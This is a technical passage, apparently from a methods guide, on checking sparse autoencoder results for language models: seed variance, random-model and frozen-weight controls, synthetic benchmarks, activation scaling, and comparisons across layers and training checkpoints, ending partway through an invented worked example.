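The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* stresses that autoencoders depend heavily on their training data. A further run on different text can show whether a latent that recurs across seeds also depends on the choice of text. If it disappears when the text changes, it does. The latent may still describe the model, because an autoencoder trained without computer code has little chance to learn a latent for code. But if the autoencoders for different layers were trained on different text, the latent's absence from one of them is poor evidence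 about that layer.

### Putting a spread on a layer statistic

Statistics that ignore which latents were learned can be much more stable across seeds than the latents themselves. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several designs on DINOv2 with different seeds. In its narrowest autoencoders with about 32 active latents, the standard deviations of L0 and explained variance were zero to the precision reported, and no design had dead latents. Yet the mean one-to-one similarity between seeds ranged from 0.67 to 0.88, depending on the design.

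Mean density, explained variance and the overall shape of the density histogram are likely to be stable across seeds. The count of dense latents is less stable, because latents near the cut-off can fall on different sides of it in different runs. *PhysSAE* reports that its summary of how concentrated causal effects were remained stable across seeds, even though individual latents did not recur. However, those were seeds of the studied network, so the result doesn't directly show how much the summary varies when only the autoencoder's seed changes.

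A small spread across seeds doesn't show that training has converged. Five untrained ReLU autoencoders with zero biases would all have an L0 near half their width, though they have learned nothing about the model. The continuation test is therefore still needed alongside the seed comparison.

To estimate the spread, compute the statistic separately for each of $S$ seeds and take the mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$. If the values are roughly normal, the 95% intervals for the average over all possible seeds and for one new run are

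$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{S}},$$

where $t$ is 2.8 for five seeds, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two. Suppose that five runs have 58, 61, 55, 63 and 58 dense latents. The mean is 59 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so the first interval runs from about 55 to 63 and the second from about 50 to 68. The second is the right one for judging a published count that comes from a single run. With only two seeds, both intervals are usually too wide to be useful, although two runs are enough to reveal a large disagreement.

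Similarities between pairs of runs need different treatment because pairs share runs. With five runs, each run belongs to four of the ten pairs, so one bad run lowers four similarities at once. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats these similarities as dependent. A simple check is to leave out each run in turn and recompute the mean from the remaining six pairs. If leaving out one run changes the mean much more than leaving out any other, that run is worth inspecting.

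Results also vary with the choice of test text, and the spread across seeds does not include this variation if every run uses the same documents. Suvorikova and colleagues estimate it by resampling whole documents, with the same resampled set for every autoencoder. This keeps tokens from one document together and preserves the dependence between runs. Because they hold the trained autoencoders fixed, their intervals cover uncertainty from the test text but not from the training seed.

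## Testing against random models and random dictionaries

A control can expose a result that the same training setup would produce from almost any data, whereas repeating a run with new seeds can't. The researcher removes some of the learning and computes the same statistic again. If the value hardly changes, the original value was not evidence of that learning.

These studies involve two trained networks, the language model and the autoencoder, and a control can remove learning from either. One control freezes part of the autoencoder at random values but keeps the trained language model. Another trains the autoencoder as usual on a language model with random weights. Researchers can also replace the language model with synthetic data built from a known list of features, which lets them check whether autoencoders that score well have recovered those features.

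### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores can show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful ones. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

| Version | What stays random | What still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | All decoder directions | The encoder |
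| Frozen encoder | All encoder directions | The activation thresholds and the decoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and the decoder within that limit |

The early plateau in reconstruction error motivated the soft-frozen version. All versions had the same settings and order of training data. These are the mean scores over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

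| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. To measure interpretability, one language model described each of 200 latents, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

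The paper's main comparison is between full training and the restricted version that does best on each measure. The soft-frozen decoder does best on reconstruction, interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder does best on probing. No single restricted version comes close to full training on every measure.

Many of the gaps are statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues ran one-sided Welch t-tests, which check whether full training has the higher mean without assuming equal variances. They made 30 comparisons per measure, across two designs, two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. On the Gemma layers alone, the counts were 20, 15 and 12 out of 20.

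The 19 non-significant results in probing and editing don't show that the versions are equal. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.03 in each group, a gap must exceed about 0.05 to reach significance. That is nearly a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's lead over guessing in one-latent probing. The published tests also leave out five-latent probing. Applying the same test to the means and standard deviations behind the table gives p-values between about 0.003 and 0.03 for it, so full training beats all three restricted versions in five-latent probing.

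### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can still align substantially with a feature. If it starts perpendicular to the feature and turns as far as the limit allows, its cosine with the feature reaches $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, compared with a typical 0.02 for a random direction.

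They also tried tighter limits. The last row here is the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Lowest cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

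Explained variance and editing performance both fall as the decoder becomes more constrained, so both depend on what the decoder learns. One-latent probing shows no such trend. The frozen decoder in the earlier table reached a higher explained variance, 0.570, because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations. Those directions already contain some information about the model, so uniformly random directions are the stricter control.

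Chanin took a published autoencoder with about 16,000 latents at the same layer and removed more of what it had learned. In one version he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. In another he randomized all the weights and set a threshold that kept L0 the same.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
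| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the probing or interpretability scores because both depend only on when latents are active. An autoencoder with a useless decoder could therefore still score well on them. Random weights lower all three scores, but without this baseline, a reader could mistake their probing accuracy of 0.744 for that of a weak autoencoder.

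The editing score drops to 0.29 with random weights, far below the 0.55 to 0.73 of the partly frozen autoencoders. The comparison is rough because the widths and settings differ, but it suggests that the parts Korznikov and colleagues left trainable account for much of the score.

### Transformers with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the control to the language model instead. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each:

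- In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Another version did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- The last used Pythia's published weights from before training.

They also created an example of failure by feeding the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that its activations carried no consistent information about the text.

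The interpretability score measured how well a language model, given a description of a latent, could judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text had activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while scores with random inputs were near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. In the smallest models, though, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores.

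A short piece of algebra shows how a network that has learned nothing can produce interpretable latents. Suppose that the input vectors are sparse sums of word-related directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is as sparse as before, so an autoencoder may still recover latents that respond to particular words. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to make their inputs even sparser. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

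Loss recovered is no help here. A randomised model predicts so badly that its loss is very poor with or without the reconstructions.

The measure that did separate the models was token entropy, which describes how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

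A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, which suggests that their latents mostly detect individual tokens. However, high entropy doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, because entropy was also high when the inputs were random.

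By contrast, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which is consistent with the larger gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) had also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language, because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

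Another possible objection is that the latents describe the random transformer correctly, since it does pass information about its input tokens from layer to layer and many latents may detect those tokens. The researchers accept that this may be so. The high scores would then be accurate, but they still couldn't show that the model learned what the latents describe.

The main runs used 100 million tokens, which could also have hidden a difference between the trained and random models. If latents for abstract concepts take longer to learn than latents for single words, a short run would make the trained model look more like a random one. Some of the experiments used a billion tokens and gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

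### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers each. Every vector was a sum of features drawn from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. (A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested groups of its latents so that each group can reconstruct the input by itself.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8.

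In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

So few features can give such good reconstruction because some features are much more frequent than others. Frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Once an autoencoder has learned the common features, learning the rest reduces the error only slightly.

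The task in which all features were equally common was hard because the features were crowded into very few dimensions. Rarity can't explain the failures there. If every active feature has a strength of 1, an inactive feature's dot product with the vector varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. On a typical vector, about 40 inactive features would then have a dot product above 1, twice the number of active features.

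TopK's success shows that the directions were nevertheless recoverable. Korznikov and colleagues think its fixed number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. They don't expect this advantage to carry over to language models, because on Gemma the restricted TopK autoencoders again scored close to the fully trained one.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active per vector. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general feature is active. Crowding is much milder here. By the same calculation, an inactive feature would look as strong as an active one in only about one vector in 60.

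They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect language models also to have more features than an autoencoder has latents. They scored each latent by F1, which is high only if the latent is active on most of the vectors that contain its feature and on few others. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained enough information to do better.

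On the benchmark, Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed inputs best but recovered features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but got worse at recovering the features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka matched the true features least well, with mean best cosines of 0.31 and 0.38 at two settings of $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of the five designs they tested, which did not include plain TopK. The measures and settings are not identical, but the reversal suggests that recovery depends heavily on the training recipe. Some of the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found may therefore reflect how they trained the autoencoders rather than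 limits of the designs. Recovery curves from longer runs would help to settle this.

Neither test establishes how well autoencoders recover features in a real model. Both assume that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows the right number of features or how often they should occur together. SynthSAEBench also sets its lowest base frequency at 5 in 10,000, so even its rarest features should be active about 100,000 times in a training run of 200 million vectors. It therefore provides little evidence about the much rarer latents that a short run harms most.

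### What equal scores leave open

A trained and a random system that get the same score on one measure may still differ on another. For example, trained and random transformers had similar interpretability scores but different token entropies, and full training always gave better reconstruction than the frozen versions.

Both groups draw this limited conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders fail to capture what trained transformers have learned.

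A clear gap over the random baseline shows that learning contributed to the score, but not that the latents are correct. In the synthetic tests, fully trained autoencoders reached a respectable explained variance even though most of their directions were wrong.

### A protocol for a layer statistic

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail. The same approach works for a statistic such as the number of dense latents in a layer:

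1. Train the autoencoder on the trained model with several seeds, and check with the continuation test that the statistic has settled.
2. Redraw the model's weights, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix. Train new autoencoders on the same layer and text, with a fresh set of model weights for each seed.
3. Return to the trained model and train autoencoders with a frozen random part. Freeze the encoder for densities and dead latents, because it determines when latents are active. Freeze the decoder for statistics about decoder directions.
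4. Keep the width, token budget and L0 the same throughout. Designs with a sparsity penalty may need a different penalty weight in each condition to reach the same L0.
5. Report all three values and the two differences from the first, with their uncertainty.

Suppose the first condition gives 60 dense latents. The other two values could suggest quite different explanations:

| Random-weight model | Frozen encoder | Likely explanation |
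|---|---|---|
| 58 | 57 | The count needs neither a trained model nor a trained encoder, so it may come from the settings or the input text |
| 58 | 12 | The encoder has learned something that is also present in an untrained model, such as which token it is reading |
| 14 | 57 | The trained model's activations produce the count even with random encoder directions, perhaps through a large shared mean |
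| 14 | 12 | The count depends on what both networks learned |

Only the last two rows are evidence that the count reflects the model's training, and only the last row shows that the encoder had to learn something to reveal this.

Each value varies between seeds, so the differences need confidence intervals. If five runs on the trained model average 60 dense latents and five on random-weight models average 52, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group, the standard error of the difference is $3\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.9$. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 12, so random weights lower the count but leave most of it.

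The continuation test has to come first because a short run can look like a failed control. If the ordinary and frozen autoencoders start from the same weights, any statistic has the same value for both at step zero. A small difference between them is informative only once the ordinary autoencoder has trained long enough to move away from those weights.

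## Comparing layers and model checkpoints without being misled

Two autoencoders can each pass the checks described so far and still suggest a difference between their layers that isn't real. A common cause is activation scale. Activation vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer in a transformer, so the same penalty weight can be strong in an early layer and weak in a late one.

### How activation scale changes the penalty

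Take a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one. Suppose one layer has activation vectors $x$, and another has the same vectors multiplied by $c$. If the second autoencoder keeps the same encoder and decoder directions but multiplies its biases by $c$, its latents become $cz$ and its reconstruction $c\hat{x}$. Its loss is then

$$\|cx - c\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i c\,z_i = c^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i z_i\right).$$

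The factor $c^2$ outside the brackets doesn't change which weights give the lowest loss, so multiplying the activations by $c$ is equivalent to dividing the penalty by $c$. A layer with four times the norm gets a quarter of the effective penalty, so it has more active latents even though its vectors carry the same information.

For a single latent whose direction carries a true signal of strength $v$, the activation $z$ that minimises $(v - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $v - \lambda/2$, or zero if $v$ is below $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a signal of strength 1 that the autoencoder reconstructs as 1/2 when $\lambda = 1$. At that penalty, signals weaker than 0.5 produce no activation. Suppose a layer has five signals along perpendicular directions, with strengths 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Only the last two activate their latents.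 If all the vectors were four times as long, the weakest signal would have a strength of 0.8, and all five signals would activate their latents.

In Ghosh and colleagues' 500-million-token ReLU runs on Gemma, cutting the penalty from 0.060 to 0.015 raised L0 from 84 to 914. By the derivation above, a norm four times as large would have the same effect. A norm 1.5 times as large, equivalent to cutting the penalty from 0.030 to 0.020, would roughly double L0.

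JumpReLU autoencoders that penalise the number of active latents are even more sensitive to activation scale. That number doesn't grow with the activations, so the same algebra gives an effective penalty of $\lambda/c^2$, or $\lambda/16$ for a layer with four times the norm. The band around each threshold where the threshold receives a gradient also becomes $c$ times narrower relative to the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that if this band is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and the autoencoder never becomes sparse. TopK avoids both problems because $k$ fixes L0 at any scale.

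Scale also affects how long training takes. The Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of the gradients, so the factor $c^2$ hardly changes its steps, but the biases have to move $c$ times as far. Lieberum and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007, which is roughly how far a parameter moves in one step when its gradient keeps the same sign. In a vector of length one with 2,304 entries, a typical entry is about 0.02, so a decoder bias that starts at zero could learn the mean in about 300 steps, compared with about 30,000 for vectors of length 100. During that time the shared offset can keep some latents active on almost every token, so the layer with the longest vectors may look undertrained long after the others have converged.

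### Normalising the activations

Rescaling each layer's activations before training removes most of this effect. Lieberum and colleagues note that the lengths of raw activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and parts of a layer. They divide all the vectors from one place in the model by a single constant, so that the mean squared length is one, and fold that constant into the autoencoder's weights after training. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, rescales each vector separately to a length of $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is its number of entries. This gives every token a similar weight in the loss, but the autoencoder can no longer learn from differences in length.

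A single constant preserves those differences, but outliers can distort it. If one token in 1,000 has a vector 100 times as long as the others, the mean squared length is about 11 times that of an ordinary vector. After rescaling, ordinary vectors have a length of 0.3, so the L1 penalty on them is about 3.3 times as strong as in a layer without outliers.

A large shared mean causes a similar error. With $r = 3$ in the earlier notation, once the decoder bias has learned the mean, the latents reconstruct vectors with a typical length of 0.32 instead of 1. It is therefore safer to subtract the mean first, then divide by the root-mean-square distance from it, leaving extreme tokens out of both calculations.

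### Matching on L0 or on reconstruction

Layers can still differ in L0 after normalisation, because some are harder to reconstruct sparsely than others. That difference may be real, but it makes other statistics hard to compare. The usual solution is to train autoencoders with several sparsity penalties at each layer and compare those that have either the same L0 or the same explained variance.

Matching on L0 compares reconstruction quality, while matching on explained variance compares the number of active latents needed. Suppose layer A reaches an explained variance of 0.80 with 40 active latents and 0.86 with 80, while layer B reaches 0.78 with 80 and 0.86 with 160. Layer B has worse reconstructions at an L0 of 80, and it needs twice as many active latents to reach an explained variance of 0.86. At a fixed width, matching on L0 also fixes the mean latent density, so only the distribution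 of densities around that mean, such as the number of dense latents, can still differ.

Autoencoders trained on different parts of a layer are better matched by explained variance than by how much they increase the model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders on the residual stream consistently increased the loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained share of the variance was roughly comparable. They suggest that each MLP or attention output is only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it affects the loss less.

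The autoencoders also need to be at the same point in their schedules. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises the penalty from zero throughout training, so a checkpoint from halfway through has half the final penalty. Doubling the length of such a run would halve the penalty at any given step, so a continuation test would have to hold the penalty at its final value. *Llama Scope* anneals $k$ from $D$ over the first 10% of training.

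Another approach is to train one autoencoder on every layer at once. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) does this for several language models. Each layer's vector for a token is a separate training example, so all layers share the same latents and training run. The researchers measured error relative to the variance, because plain squared error would have given more weight to the layers with the largest norms. Across 10 million tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt they were much more often active at just one.

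Sharing one autoencoder across layers removes differences between separate runs, but it may hide differences between layers. The layers compete for the same latents, and a latent that is dead at one layer counts as alive if it is active at another. The reconstructions can also be inaccurate. With 32 active latents, inserting them raised the next-token loss by 0.43 for Pythia-160M and by 1.48 for Gemma 2 2B. A difference between layers in the shared latents could therefore partly reflect reconstruction error.

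### When the sparsity setting is wrong

More training can repair an unfinished run but not a badly chosen L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features. At 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. At 5, the mixing affected every latent.

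Training at too low an L0 moves the autoencoder away from the true features. With five active latents, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of one built by hand from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also started an autoencoder at the correct solution for a smaller data set, set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and found that training mixed the features. They prove that the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low.

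Correcting L0 later in training may not be enough. In another experiment they moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for 5,000 more. Autoencoders that started at 20 recovered the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong features at the end. Although the final 5,000 steps were a fairly short test of recovery, the result favours schedules that begin with too many active latents, as sparsity warm-up and the schedule in *Llama Scope* do. If a continuation test suggests that L0 was too low, starting again is better than relaxing the penalty and resuming.

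Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. As a partial substitute, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions in one autoencoder. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, which raises this average. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that point. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they may be too sparse.

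The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out a value that is too low, because the minimum is sometimes very broad. The measure also works only on a trained autoencoder. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only 0.017, so a decoder that has barely changed from its random initialization would score very well.

Using the same L0 for every layer can therefore create a false difference between them too. If 60 active latents are enough for one layer but far too few for another, the second will have more mixed latents even after unlimited training. Repeating the comparison at half and twice the chosen L0 can show whether a conclusion depends on it.

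Increasing $k$ also has a drawback. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 for every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, with three seeds each. They called latents with densities between 0.005 and 0.05 rare, although many of these would count as fairly common elsewhere.

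| Setting | Values | Share of rare activations that survive a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents ($k$) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

A larger $k$ made rare latents less reliable, while width had little effect. The larger $k$ also improved reconstruction. At the largest width, squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. A researcher who raises $k$ in a difficult layer to match another layer's explained variance may therefore make the difficult layer's rare latents look less stable.

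Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to latents crowding around the cut-off. With $k = 128$, the gap between the last latent selected and the first one rejected was below 0.01 on 54% of examples, compared with 10% for $k = 32$. When the gap is this narrow, small changes in wording can swap the latents on either side of the cut-off. The share of narrow gaps is comparable between layers only after normalisation, because multiplying the activations by four also makes every gap four times as wide.

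The effect is less certain to persist after full training, because these runs used at most 10 million tokens and reliability was still changing. For the autoencoder with 3,072 latents and $k = 32$, reliability fell from 0.802 at 200,000 tokens to 0.650 at 10 million. For the one with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, it fell from 0.793 to 0.585. The less trained autoencoders thus looked more reliable, and the difference between the two settings grew with training. The paraphrase test also averaged the activation vectors over each text, while the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens.

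### Separate autoencoders for each model checkpoint

Comparing checkpoints to study how a language model develops during training raises the same problems as comparing layers. Two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds may share fewer than half of their latents. So if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and find that 60% of latents disappeared between checkpoints, that does not show that the model changed. Activation norms can also change as the model trains, which alters the effective penalty.

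The minimum control is to train two autoencoders with different seeds at each checkpoint. If 55% of latents match between seeds at one checkpoint and 52% match between neighbouring checkpoints, there is little evidence that the model changed. If only 20% match between checkpoints, the evidence is much stronger.

### Starting each autoencoder from the last one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called SAE-Track to reduce the differences between fits. SAE-Track trains the first autoencoder from random weights, then starts each later one from the final weights of the autoencoder for the previous model checkpoint. In the paper's Pythia-410M example, the first autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The whole series took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about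 17 billion if every autoencoder had needed 300 million.

Because a latent keeps its index, the researchers could follow its meaning and direction through the model's training. Latents for single tokens were present from the start, while latents for broader concepts formed gradually. Many decoder directions kept turning after the latents' meanings had stabilised.

The shared starting point also biases the method towards continuity. A latent that already reconstructs something useful may stay where it is even if a fresh run would have used it differently, so the method can miss features that appear or disappear. Because the updates are short, latents may also lag behind changes in the model. In the Gemma run of Korznikov and colleagues, most decoder directions were still close to their starting values after 25 million tokens, so 15 million may be too few.

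The drift could also overstate how much the model changed. Later autoencoders in the series have had more training in total, so some of the drift may be the first autoencoder's unfinished learning. The checkpoint schedule could make this drift look like a phase of the model's development. The researchers updated the autoencoder every 1,000 steps between steps 1,000 and 23,000 of Pythia's training, and every 5,000 steps after that. The autoencoder therefore received five times as much training per model step in the earlier period, and its directions might have turned faster then even if the model was changing at a constant rate.

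Xu and colleagues tested for bias by running the series in reverse from the final checkpoint. The overall pattern was similar, which makes it less likely that early latents had used up the available capacity. But the similarity doesn't rule out drift from continued training, since directions would move away from their final values in either order. The null-step control described earlier, with the same sequence of updates, would test for this more directly.

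Their evidence that features form gradually is less exposed to this problem, because the intermediate autoencoders don't affect it. They chose the 25 examples that most strongly activated each latent in the final autoencoder, then measured how similar the model's own activation vectors for those examples were at each earlier checkpoint. But the measurement misses any feature that formed and later vanished, because the choice of examples depends on the final autoencoder.

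A large shared mean can also disrupt the tracking. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, the cosine between unrelated activation vectors rose to nearly 1. At a cosine of 0.99, the mean is about ten times as long as the typical distance from it. Unless the data are centred, a mean that large is enough to make many latents in a newly initialised autoencoder always active. Xu and colleagues advise focusing on checkpoints after this stage.

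### Fitting several checkpoints together

A crosscoder avoids the sequence by learning from all the checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, the encoder combines the activation vectors from all the checkpoints and computes one set of latents:

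$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{enc}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W_{dec}^{\theta}\,f(x) + b_{dec}^{\theta}.$$

Here $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation vector at checkpoint $\theta$. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, whose columns can have any length. The sparsity penalty depends on each latent's value multiplied by the length of its decoder column, so training shortens the column at any checkpoint where the latent doesn't help reconstruction. Ge and colleagues treated this length as the feature's strength at that checkpoint, and used linear probes to check that this is reasonable.

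The crosscoder study found that many features began to form around step 1,000. Most features' directions before that point were nearly perpendicular to their later ones, and they then kept rotating, but more slowly. SAE-Track also found continued rotation. This agreement is some evidence for the rotation because a crosscoder doesn't initialise one decoder from another, although the two studies used different models and layers.

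Crosscoders have a different bias towards continuity. Each latent has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint, so it cannot respond to one kind of text early in training and another kind later. If a feature in the model changes in this way, the crosscoder has to split it into several latents or average over the change.

The encoder also uses information from later checkpoints to reconstruct earlier ones. Suppose a late-forming feature detects legal language. The early model may respond only to individual words such as "court", but its activations will still differ on average between legal and other texts. The decoder can use that difference, so the feature may appear to have existed before the model could detect legal language in general. The penalty reduces this effect by shortening decoder columns that help only slightly, but it may also hide a real feature that is still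 weak.

Activation scale also affects comparisons between checkpoints. If the activation vectors at one checkpoint are twice as long as at another, the decoder columns need to be twice as long to reconstruct them, and a feature of constant relative strength seems to double in strength. Checkpoints with longer vectors also have more influence on the squared error. Normalising each checkpoint separately avoids both effects.

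The choice of checkpoints affects how persistent a feature appears. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its decoder length was above 0.3, and found that most of the features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. But 20 of their 32 checkpoints came before step 10,000 in a 143,000-step run. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 66% of checkpoints, while one that formed at step 14,000 and lasted for the remaining 90% of training would be present at only 38%. Weighting checkpoints by the steps between them and trying several cut-offs for decoder length would make feature lifetimes easier to interpret.

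### A worked diagnosis

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains ReLU autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layers 4, 12 and 20 of a language model. Each run uses the same L1 penalty and 50 million tokens. In a first draft, the researcher claims that 98% of features are active in layer 20, far more than in the other two layers.

**Definition of the count.** The draft counts a latent as active if it was active at least once in 10,000 tokens. The researcher repeats the count on 10 million tokens and adds some other statistics:

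| Statistic | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at least once in 10,000 tokens | 61% | 64% | 98% |
| Active at least once in 10 million tokens | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| L0 | 70 | 82 | 905 |
| Dense latents | 40 | 46 | 1,900 |
| Typical distance from the mean activation | 10 | 11 | 40 |

The larger sample removes most of the difference in the original count. Layer 20 still has a much higher L0 and many more dense latents, so the researcher stops using the percentage and investigates the dense latents instead.

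**Activation scale.** Layer 20's activations vary about four times as much as those in the other layers, so its effective penalty is about a quarter as strong. The researcher centres and rescales the activations of all three layers, then trains new autoencoders with penalties adjusted to give an L0 of 80. The numbers of dense latents are now 42, 47 and 130. Scale accounted for most, but not all, of the original excess of dense latents in layer 20.

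**Held-out loss.** Explained variance is 0.84 in layer 4, 0.82 in layer 12 and 0.71 in layer 20. Layer 20 could just be harder to reconstruct, so the researcher trains three narrower autoencoders there until their losses settle. Extrapolating from them gives an expected value of 0.80 at the full width. Layer 20 falls 0.09 short of this, while layers 4 and 12 are within 0.01 of their own expected values, so layer 20's autoencoder probably needs more training.

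**Continued training.** The researcher extends all three runs at a constant learning rate and keeps L0 close to 80. Explained variance in layer 20 rises to 0.80, and the numbers of dense latents in layers 4 and 12 hardly change. For layer 20, consider two possible outcomes:

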